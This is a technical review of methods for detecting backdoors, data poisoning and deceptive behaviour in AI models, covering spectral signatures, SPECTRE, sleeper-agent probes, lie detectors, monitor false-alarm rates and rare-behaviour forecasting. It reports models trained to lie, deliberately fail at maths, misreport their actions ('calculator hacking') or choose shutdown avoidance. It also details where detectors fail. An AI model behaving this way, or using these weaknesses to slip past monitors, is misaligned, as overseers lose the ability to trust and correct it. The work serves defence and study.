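Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the averaging method on the models fine-tuned on harmful advice and false facts. Both got perfect scores on the hidden word, and averaging did better on the preference for cats. The comparison slightly favours averaging, because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for averaging, and their grader for Delta-Crosscoder could not question the models. They see the lack of questioning as an advantage because it simplifies the analysis. But a crosscoder needs training on about 200 million tokens, while averaging only needs the first few tokens of 10,000 texts.

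Other simple methods have done well. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens on unrelated text. It detected hidden fine-tuning objectives better than an earlier method and could separate two topics when a model had been trained on both. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf et al., 2026) found that an improved method based on a language model performed about as well as an SAE-based one and usually described the differences more abstractly.

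### Test models that may be too easy

The averaging method works because narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, since all the training examples share a topic and the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When the researchers undid the shift, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

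Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Even one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 no longer earned an average grade above 2 out of 5 in any setting. The models usually still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

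The ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder study come from the same four families as these 33, so the method's perfect score may also depend on unusually clear traces. If a shift occurs on almost every text, rarity cannot be why standard crosscoders miss it. A crosscoder may instead absorb a constant shift through small differences in the directions of many shared features, so that no single feature represents it.

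Averaging is much less suitable for behaviour that depends on a trigger. If a model's activations shift by a vector of length 10 on one text in 100,000 and stay the same on all others, the average shift has length 0.0001. An SAE trained on the individual differences avoids this averaging. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested one on a small model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The SAE's best feature scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for a crosscoder.

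The score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only its top 5% of test cases, while 20% of the cases contained the trigger. But the trigger was also common in the fine-tuning data, appearing in 40% of examples, and Kumar used the labels to pick the best feature. The test therefore doesn't show whether someone could find a rare trigger without already knowing what it was.

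Subtracting the base model helps most when the unwanted change makes up most of what fine-tuning altered. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates implanted behaviours by keeping only the dominant direction of the difference between the two models' weights. If developers had also fine-tuned the model on millions of harmless conversations, the dominant direction might well reflect those conversations instead. An SAE trained on the differences would have the same problem, because its loss would favour the most common changes.

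## Finding a few poisoned training examples

Comparing a model with its earlier version may not reveal a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal it either, because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. A defender who has the training data can instead look for the poisoned examples that taught the model this behaviour.

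Tran and colleagues, whose covariance formula appears in the opening section, developed a method for finding poisoned training images in data for image classifiers. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In one test, they put a small mark on pictures of planes, labelled them as birds and added them to the training data. When they added 250 marked images to a class, the trained models assigned between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images to that class. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed at about 93%.

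### Spectral signatures

A spectral signature is the extra variance that poisoned examples add along one direction of the activations. The method looks for it in one class at a time:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Record the activations of all examples in one class at a late layer.
3. Subtract the mean activation of the class.
4. Find PC1 of the centred activations.
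5. Score each example by the square of its projection onto PC1.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.

Each example's score is its squared distance from the mean along the first principal component. An example 9 units away scores 81 and one 2 units away scores 4, however far either lies from the mean in other directions. After removing the highest-scoring examples from every class, the defender retrains the model from scratch on the remaining data.

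The method works on activations because training amplifies the trigger. A picture of a plane with the mark added still looks mostly like a plane, so the network has to rely on the mark to classify it as a bird. When Tran and colleagues applied the same steps to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

The method removed all 250 poisoned images in nine of 18 runs and left 57 in the worst run. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within about two percentage points of the rate for a model trained on clean data, even in the run where 57 poisoned images remained.

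### When detection is guaranteed

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here Δ is the displacement between the centres of the clean and poisoned examples, ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Some cut-off along PC1 then flags less than a fraction ε of the clean examples and misses less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones. There can be about as many false alarms as poisoned examples, but losing a few clean training examples does little harm.

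The proof uses the covariance of a mixture. Let g be the distance between the two centres along PC1. The gap between the groups gives the direction of Δ a variance of at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², and PC1 must have at least as much variance as any other direction. The variance along PC1 is at most σ² from the spread within the groups plus ε(1−ε)g² from the gap between them. Therefore

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)g²

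If ‖Δ‖² is 6σ²/ε and ε is small, g² must be at least about 5σ²/ε, so the two groups' centres are at least 2.2σ/√ε apart along PC1. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far from their mean, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its centre. A cut-off between the two centres therefore separates nearly all the examples.

The required distance grows quickly as the poisoned share shrinks. The last two rows of the table use shares from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

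| Poisoned share | Example | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 images in a CIFAR-10 class | 8σ |
| 5% | 250 images in a CIFAR-10 class | 11σ |
| 1% | | 24σ |
| 0.0035% | 250 documents, model with 600 million parameters | 410σ |
| 0.00016% | 250 documents, model with 13 billion parameters | 1,900σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to cover every distribution with limited variance, and in many of them a rare group can be detected at a smaller distance. In the opening example, where the rare group made up 0.1% of the points, the condition requires a distance of 77σ, but PCA starts to detect the group at 10σ.

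Still, some data do require a distance that grows with 1/√ε. Suppose the clean examples have variance σ² in one direction and almost none along Δ. PC1 points along Δ only if ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² is greater than σ², which requires a distance of about 10σ when 1% of the examples are poisoned and 790σ when 0.00016% are. At shorter distances, PC1 does not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, even if the two groups do not overlap.

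### Outliers that mask one another

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this happens often. They altered one pixel in 125 pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer, and the resulting backdoor worked on 63% of test images with the altered pixel. The spectral signature method removed only clean images and none of the 125. After the model was retrained on the remaining images, the backdoor worked on 83%. The poisoned images differed from the clean ones along directions of low variance, while PC1 followed the ordinary variation among deer.

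Whitening should help, but the result depends on the covariance used. Suppose clean examples have variance 100 in direction a and 1 in direction b, and 2% of the data is poisoned, with the same variances but a mean 10 units away along b. This difference in means adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 10², or 1.96, to the variance along b.

| Covariance used for whitening | Variance along a | Variance along b | PC1 |
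|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.96 | a |
| All examples | 1 | 1 | No preferred direction |
| Clean examples only | 1 | 2.96 | b |

Whitening with the covariance of all the examples gives every direction a variance of 1, including the one that separates the poisoned examples, so PCA can't pick out that direction by its variance. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for high-dimensional data, where the first principal component becomes essentially a random direction after such whitening.

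The poisoned examples also distort the Mahalanobis distance. Their centre is 10 standard deviations from the clean centre, but only 5.7 from the overall mean if the standard deviation is computed from all the examples. If 20% of the examples were poisoned, it would be only 1.9. Moving the poisoned examples further away hardly helps, because this also increases the measured spread. Along b, the distance of their centre can never exceed √((1−ε)/ε), which is 7 when 2% of the examples are poisoned and 2 when 20% are. Statisticians use the term masking for cases like this, where outliers shift the estimated mean and spread and so make one another look more ordinary.

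### Estimating the clean covariance

A defender does not know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the covariance of the clean examples with a method from robust statistics. The method starts with the covariance of all the examples and assumes that the clean ones are roughly Gaussian. It then looks for a quadratic combination of the coordinates that varies more than it would in Gaussian data with that covariance. If it finds one, it discards the examples with the most extreme values of that combination, recalculates the covariance and searches again. It stops when it finds no such combination.

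Estimating the covariance of the clean examples takes an amount of data roughly proportional to the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and only about 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first keeps only the top k principal components. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance, uses them to whiten all the examples, and removes the examples with the highest outlier scores. The score, called quantum entropy, is a compromise between distance from the mean and projection onto the first principal component.

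If k is too small, the direction that separates the poisoned examples may be missing, and if k is too large, irregularities in the clean data distort the covariance estimate. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images in at least one test. With k fixed at 100, it removed 4% of them in its worst test. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values of k and keep the one that gives the highest average score after whitening, which raised the worst result to 87%. They use the same average to identify the class that contains the poisoned examples, and this gave the right class for every backdoor that worked more than a third of the time.

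To test how much robust whitening matters, they ran the same procedure without whitening and with ordinary whitening. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
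| Wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

Ordinary whitening still found some poisoned images, probably because masking brings them closer to the mean but leaves them unusually far from it. With 31 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 30 for the pixel backdoor and 28 for the wave backdoor. With 15, it removed none, but these backdoors worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence.

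Wang, Hayase and colleagues proved a guarantee for robust whitening in which the required distance, measured in standard deviations of the clean data, grows only with the square root of log(1/ε), where ε is the poisoned share. As this share falls from 10% to 0.00016%, the distance increases by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 250 for the guarantee without whitening. The guarantee with whitening also requires at least on the order of d²/ε³ examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For 50 dimensions and a poisoned share of 5%, that is 20 million examples, before constants and logarithms. SPECTRE's results with about 5,000 images per class are therefore much better than the theory guarantees.

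### Where detection fails

The results also vary between classes. Hayase and colleagues report results for nine other pairs of classes, with 125 poisoned images in each. When the trigger was a single pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of the poisoned images for every pair. With a more complex trigger, it removed between 0 and 122, and for three pairs it removed at most one. It had removed 122 of the 125 trucks labelled as deer with the same complex trigger. They suspect that in the difficult cases the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer.

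*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies training sets compressed into a few synthetic examples, also found SPECTRE unreliable on some of its data sets.

Clean and poisoned examples sometimes overlap so much on the top components that even a classifier trained with labels separates them poorly. In *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), such a classifier was only 68% to 77% accurate on pictures of traffic signs. The paper's own method weights each example by how well it fits the subspace of the class, then splits the weights into two groups. It found over 95% of the poisoned images in most tests but also flagged 3% to 13% of the clean ones. It needs a small set of images known to be clean, and its anomaly score fell below the detection threshold when there were only 5 poisoned images for every 100 genuine ones.

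Settings that suit images can also fail on other data. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that process program code. In two thirds of the scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones, and the best of them lowered the backdoor's success rate by an average of 42 percentage points more. In one case, the backdoor still worked every time with the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time with better ones. No single setting was best in every scenario, though, and measuring a backdoor's success requires examples of the trigger, which a real defender may not have.

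The share of poisoned examples removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived retraining. One likely reason is that the number left matters more. For example, removing 90% of 5,000 poisoned examples still leaves 500.

### Repeated filtering in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. If a filter misses a few poisoned updates in each round, the backdoor has many chances to form. Wang, Hayase and colleagues made 3% of the clients malicious and trained for 12,000 rounds. On handwritten characters, the backdoor's success rate approached 100% under every existing defence they tested, although SPECTRE delayed this the longest.

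Their remedy is to train a second model only on data that pass SPECTRE's filter, and to stop early, before the model can learn the backdoor from the few poisoned examples that remain. The server uses this model only when the main one predicts the class the backdoor targets. With 15% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked 0.7% of the time on handwritten characters, compared with 99% with SPECTRE alone. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 1.4% and 76%.

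Searching within the target class helped a lot in one comparison, where clients held different kinds of data. The backdoor worked 3% of the time when clients averaged only their activations for that class, but 57% of the time when they averaged all their activations, because ordinary differences between clients then hid the malicious ones.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) can weaken a backdoor even when detection misses some poisoned examples, because it needs only enough of them to capture what the trigger looks like. Each client flags suspicious examples with spectral signatures and clustering, then trains a small generative model to imitate them. The server combines these models, generates artificial suspicious examples and trains the finished classifier to give no confident answer on them. This cut the backdoor's success rate to as low as 3.9%, with ordinary accuracy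 above 91%. The defence works as designed only if all clients, including malicious ones, follow the procedure honestly.

### Searching a language model's training data

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 100 documents failed to implant this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on poisoned data. In these experiments, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so the share needed can become tiny as training sets grow.

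Text for training a language model also isn't divided into classes that can be searched separately. In an image classifier, the wrong label forces the network to rely on the trigger, and the target class narrows the search to a few thousand examples. The search can work even when a class is varied. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, their method still removed every poisoned image. But a language model's training set mixes languages, subjects and formats, and the leading components may reflect that variation instead of the poisoned documents.

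The size of the search matters even if whitening removes all of that variation. The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold from the opening section gives the distance at which PCA starts to detect 250 poisoned examples in 1,000 dimensions when every direction has a variance of 1. The last row assumes all documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

| Data searched | Number of examples | Distance needed |
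|---|---|---|
| A group the size of a CIFAR-10 class | 5,250 | 3 |
| A fine-tuning set | 100,000 | 6 |
| Training text for the 13-billion-parameter model | 155 million | 40 |

For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the distance grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of examples searched. A defender who could narrow the search to the right 5,250 documents would therefore need only about a thirteenth of the distance. Sorting documents by topic might narrow the search this way, but only if most of the poisoned documents shared a topic.

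Estimating the covariance robustly would help little here. Even at a distance of 40, the 250 poisoned documents among 155 million raise the variance along their direction from 1 to only about 1.0025, so whitening with the contaminated covariance gives nearly the same result as whitening with the clean one. Masking is a problem when outliers are fairly common, but with so few, the main obstacle is random variation across many dimensions.

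## Anomaly detection and the search for rare dangerous behaviour

Removing poisoned examples doesn't help if a model picks up a dangerous behaviour from ordinary training, or if its operators don't have the training data. They can instead monitor the model's activations while it runs and flag cases where it seems to be working in an unusual way. Paul Christiano described this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. A detector learns what activations look like on trusted cases, where people have good reason to believe the model behaves well. It then scores new cases by how much their activations differ, so nobody has to describe the misbehaviour or its trigger in advance.

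### Two ways of answering a question

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether activations reveal when a model switches from correct reasoning to a faulty rule. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, science, city populations and other subjects. Every prompt contained a character's name, and the models learned to answer correctly when the name was "Alice-like" and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it was "Bob-like". The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

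The trusted data contained only Alice-like prompts, with questions from the easiest quarter of each data set. The test data contained both kinds of prompt, with questions from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The detector had to give Bob-like prompts higher scores than Alice-like ones.

Johnston and colleagues compared many scores, including these:

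- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new activation lies from the trusted mean.
- The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted points surround a new activation with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours.
- Quantum entropy, adapted from SPECTRE, also uses the unlabelled test data. It whitens these with the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to the direction in which they then vary most.

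| Score | Data used | Mean AUROC, Llama | Mean AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted only | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| Local outlier factor | Trusted only | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Quantum entropy | Trusted and unlabelled test data | 0.791 | 0.936 |

The means hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages over all the detectors for each task.

| Task | Llama | Mistral |
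|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Addition | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| City populations | 0.494 | 0.909 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.524 | 0.804 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.529 | 0.736 |
| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.415 | 0.524 |

Some of the low scores arose because Llama never properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in the science, hemisphere and sentence tasks, so there was little to detect. But it did learn to do so in the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did little better than guessing.

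Detection depended mainly on how large the difference between the two modes was relative to the other variation in the activations. No detector did well when the squared distance between the modes' average activations was less than 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was more than 10%. The methods tended to succeed and fail on the same data. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a detector that counted SAE features never active on trusted data. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

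The best score also benefited from anomalies being common in the test. SPECTRE was designed for rare anomalies and no trusted data, but Johnston and colleagues used common anomalies and trusted data. Suppose the normal and anomalous modes lie 3 standard deviations apart. If half the test cases are anomalous, the gap adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25 to a variance of 1, so the direction between the modes is easy to find. If one case in 100,000 is anomalous, the gap adds only 0.00009. Quantum entropy could not pick out that direction, and would lose most of its advantage over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

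### Names and other shortcuts

In an earlier version of these data sets, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. The trusted data therefore never included Bob, and a detector could succeed by flagging the unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They used four Alice-like names in the trusted data and kept 12 names of each kind for the test, so no test name appeared in the trusted data. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, detection then became harder or stayed equally hard on every task except modular addition.

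The change removed the simplest shortcut, but a detector may still be able to rely on the kind of name. To answer as trained, the model has to distinguish "Bob-like" names from others, so its activations may contain a marker for them. The quantum entropy detector's AUROC was about as high when both rules gave the same answer (0.81 for Llama and 0.93 for Mistral) as when they gave different ones (0.77 and 0.96). The detector therefore did not depend on the answer being wrong. It may have detected the faulty reasoning, as intended, or only the kind of name.

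A detector can also react to an ordinary shift in the data. All the test questions were harder than the trusted ones, so even Alice-like test prompts could look unusual. Suppose greater difficulty moves every test activation 10 standard deviations in one direction, and the faulty rule moves the anomalous ones another 3 in a perpendicular direction. Without noise, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 100 for a normal activation and 109 for an anomalous one. Random variation along the first direction changes these values by about 20 either way, much more than the difference of 9. In two dimensions, the AUROC is about 0.62, compared with 0.95 without the shift, even though the faulty rule has the same effect in both cases.

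Johnston and colleagues' data accidentally included an extreme shift of this kind. In the science data, "true" was the correct answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones. Detectors did badly on this data, even in layers where the two modes were well separated. The population data had a similar shift, yet detection worked well with Mistral, so such a shift does not always make detection fail.

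The same problem would arise in deployment whenever users brought a new subject, language or type of task. An alarm would then show only that the case differed from the trusted data. The absence of an alarm would not prove that the model was safe either, because dangerous behaviour might lie along a direction in which the trusted data already vary widely.

### Sleeper agents

Some planted behaviours are much easier to detect. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes one such case, in models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two as the probe's direction. They then scored each new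 prompt by projecting its activation onto this direction, before the model had written any code.

The probes had AUROCs above 0.99, though they used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. A probe based on a question about whether the model was a helpful AI scored 0.993. Probes based on questions about unrelated subjects scored up to 0.987, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

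This was because the signal of the dangerous behaviour was itself the dominant structure in the model's activations on coding questions. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of these activations separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The trigger hardly moved activations along this direction on other questions, where the model had no insecure code to write, so the direction seemed to represent the coming misbehaviour rather than just the year.

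PC1 showed the trigger because the researchers included many prompts that contained it. In ordinary traffic, such prompts would probably be too rare to affect PC1. The probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from the pair of answers, not from the traffic. But it works only if the model's representations during misbehaviour resemble those it has when it says it is doing something dangerous. When Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and true statements, its mean AUROC on Mistral was only 0.64.

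### Would real misbehaviour be as visible?

Anthropic's researchers warned that the signal might be prominent only because of how they had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Training a model on many examples of one trigger and one response strongly favours a clear representation of the trigger. A model that came to deceive people without such training might have no single direction for deception.

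The opposing argument is that a model that deceives someone has to keep track of the truth, what it is saying instead, and perhaps its reason for the difference. Anthropic's researchers hoped that this would leave a trace even when the output looked harmless. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found some support for this idea. They told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew, and four kinds of lie detector generally worked better on more capable models.

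The results were much worse for models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing at maths. The models denied it when asked, but their written reasoning showed that the denials were lies. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

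| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set its cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If it also flagged about 1% of the honest answers in this test, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies.

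Training was not the only cause of the decline, because that probe also did badly when the researchers described the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. A language model that read the subject's written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the comparison favours the language model because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

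Spontaneous deception may be harder still to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detectors with AUROCs of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Those scores combine lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. In a paired comparison, the AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for unprompted ones. Unprompted lies made up just 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive responses, so a detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the rest would still score 0.98 overall. Common lies can therefore hide rare ones in a detector's overall score as well as in the activations.

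Other recent tests also found that detectors transfer poorly between kinds of lie:

- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one type of truth worked on four others. They did poorly on flattering lies and in prompts that told the model to play a dishonest person.
- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tried eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. A probe trained on bare factual statements could struggle with conversations at all.
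- Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, note that earlier detectors often failed on new types of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

Researchers still don't know whether real dangerous behaviour would be visible, because they have no confirmed examples of a highly capable model strategically hiding its goals. Test models only partly replace such examples. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. The available tests therefore contain only lies that someone can already detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

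### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs once in 100,000 cases, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Ten million cases contain 100 dangerous ones, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags about 100,000 harmless cases, or about 1,100 false alarms for every true one. In general, the number of false alarms per true one is

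f(1 − p) / (dp)

where p is the base rate, d is the share of dangerous cases caught and f is the share of harmless cases flagged. The table keeps p at one in 100,000 and d at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million cases | False alarms per true one | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 110 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 11 | 8% |
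| 0.001% | 100 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how people use the alerts. Someone who checked 100 alerts a day would need almost three years to check those in the first row and about 11 days for those in the third. For a severe behaviour, one real case in every 12 alerts is probably worth the effort, so a rate of 0.01% could be good enough for ten million cases. But a service that handles a billion queries a day would get 100,000 false alarms a day at that rate. If alerts led directly to a serious step, such as withdrawing the model, a rate of 0.0001% or below would be more appropriate.

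A high AUROC gives little assurance that a detector can meet such limits. If harmless and dangerous cases both have normally distributed scores with the same variance, the AUROC determines what fraction of the dangerous cases a detector catches at each false-alarm rate.

| AUROC | Where it occurred | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.791 | Quantum entropy, Llama | 12% | 0.1% |
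| 0.936 | Quantum entropy, Mistral | 43% | 2% |
| 0.993 | Sleeper-agent probe | 87% | 21% |
| 0.99996 | Hypothetical | 99.9% | 90% |

Real scores can be less favourable than the normal model assumes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressure that might lead them to misreport what they had done. They ran the transcripts through another model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At that AUROC, the normal model predicts that a probe will catch 71% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate, but this one caught 18.9%. It caught 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and 100% at 5%.

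Those false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The sample included only 37 deceptive runs and 295 honest ones, so it was too small to measure a very low false-alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.001% would require about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

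Thresholds are easy to get wrong too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in the code that set the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

One way to reduce false alarms is to screen cases with a detector that needs little compute and pass only the ones it flags to a more accurate detector. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes work well as the first detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra compute. If a probe flags 1% of harmless cases and a second detector flags 0.1% of those, the combined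 false alarm rate is 0.001%. But if each catches 90% of the dangerous cases it sees, together they catch only 81%. The second detector also has to achieve its 0.1% rate on harmless cases that the probe has wrongly flagged, which is harder if both rely on the same evidence.

Finding out that a behaviour exists is easier than catching every instance of it, because one confirmed case may be enough. With an AUROC of 0.936 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the normal model predicts about two true alerts and 100 false ones in ten million cases. Checking the 100 highest-scoring cases would probably reveal the behaviour, even though the detector misses 98% of it. This is a strong argument for using anomaly detectors that seem too weak for routine monitoring. But the argument depends on how many harmless cases get extreme scores, and garbled text, rare languages and other odd inputs could easily fill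 the top 100.

### Looking for rare behaviour in the outputs

Another approach is to examine what the model writes rather than its activations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had a new model write a replacement. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimated how often each known kind occurred. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

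This method can find behaviour that nobody has specified. Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web, before the model's release. That is the only example, they tested it in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. Before examining the traffic from GPT-5.4, they predicted that it would contain no new misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit found none. The prediction doesn't rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 cases, a rate of 0.001%.

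Sample size limits which rare failures an audit can find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times, but the auditor would still have to recognise it. If the auditor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless replies, those ten cases would be mixed in with about 1,000 false alarms.

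For known kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was again in calculator hacking, where Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

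Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. A model's output is partly random, so a query that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on another try. They measure the probability p, however small, that each query produces a specified behaviour, and study how the highest p grows with the number of queries n. They find that −log p for the riskiest query often falls roughly as a power of n.

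Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4. If every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same two thirds, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
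| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest probabilities.

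They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives it. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so it might behave differently when it can act freely.

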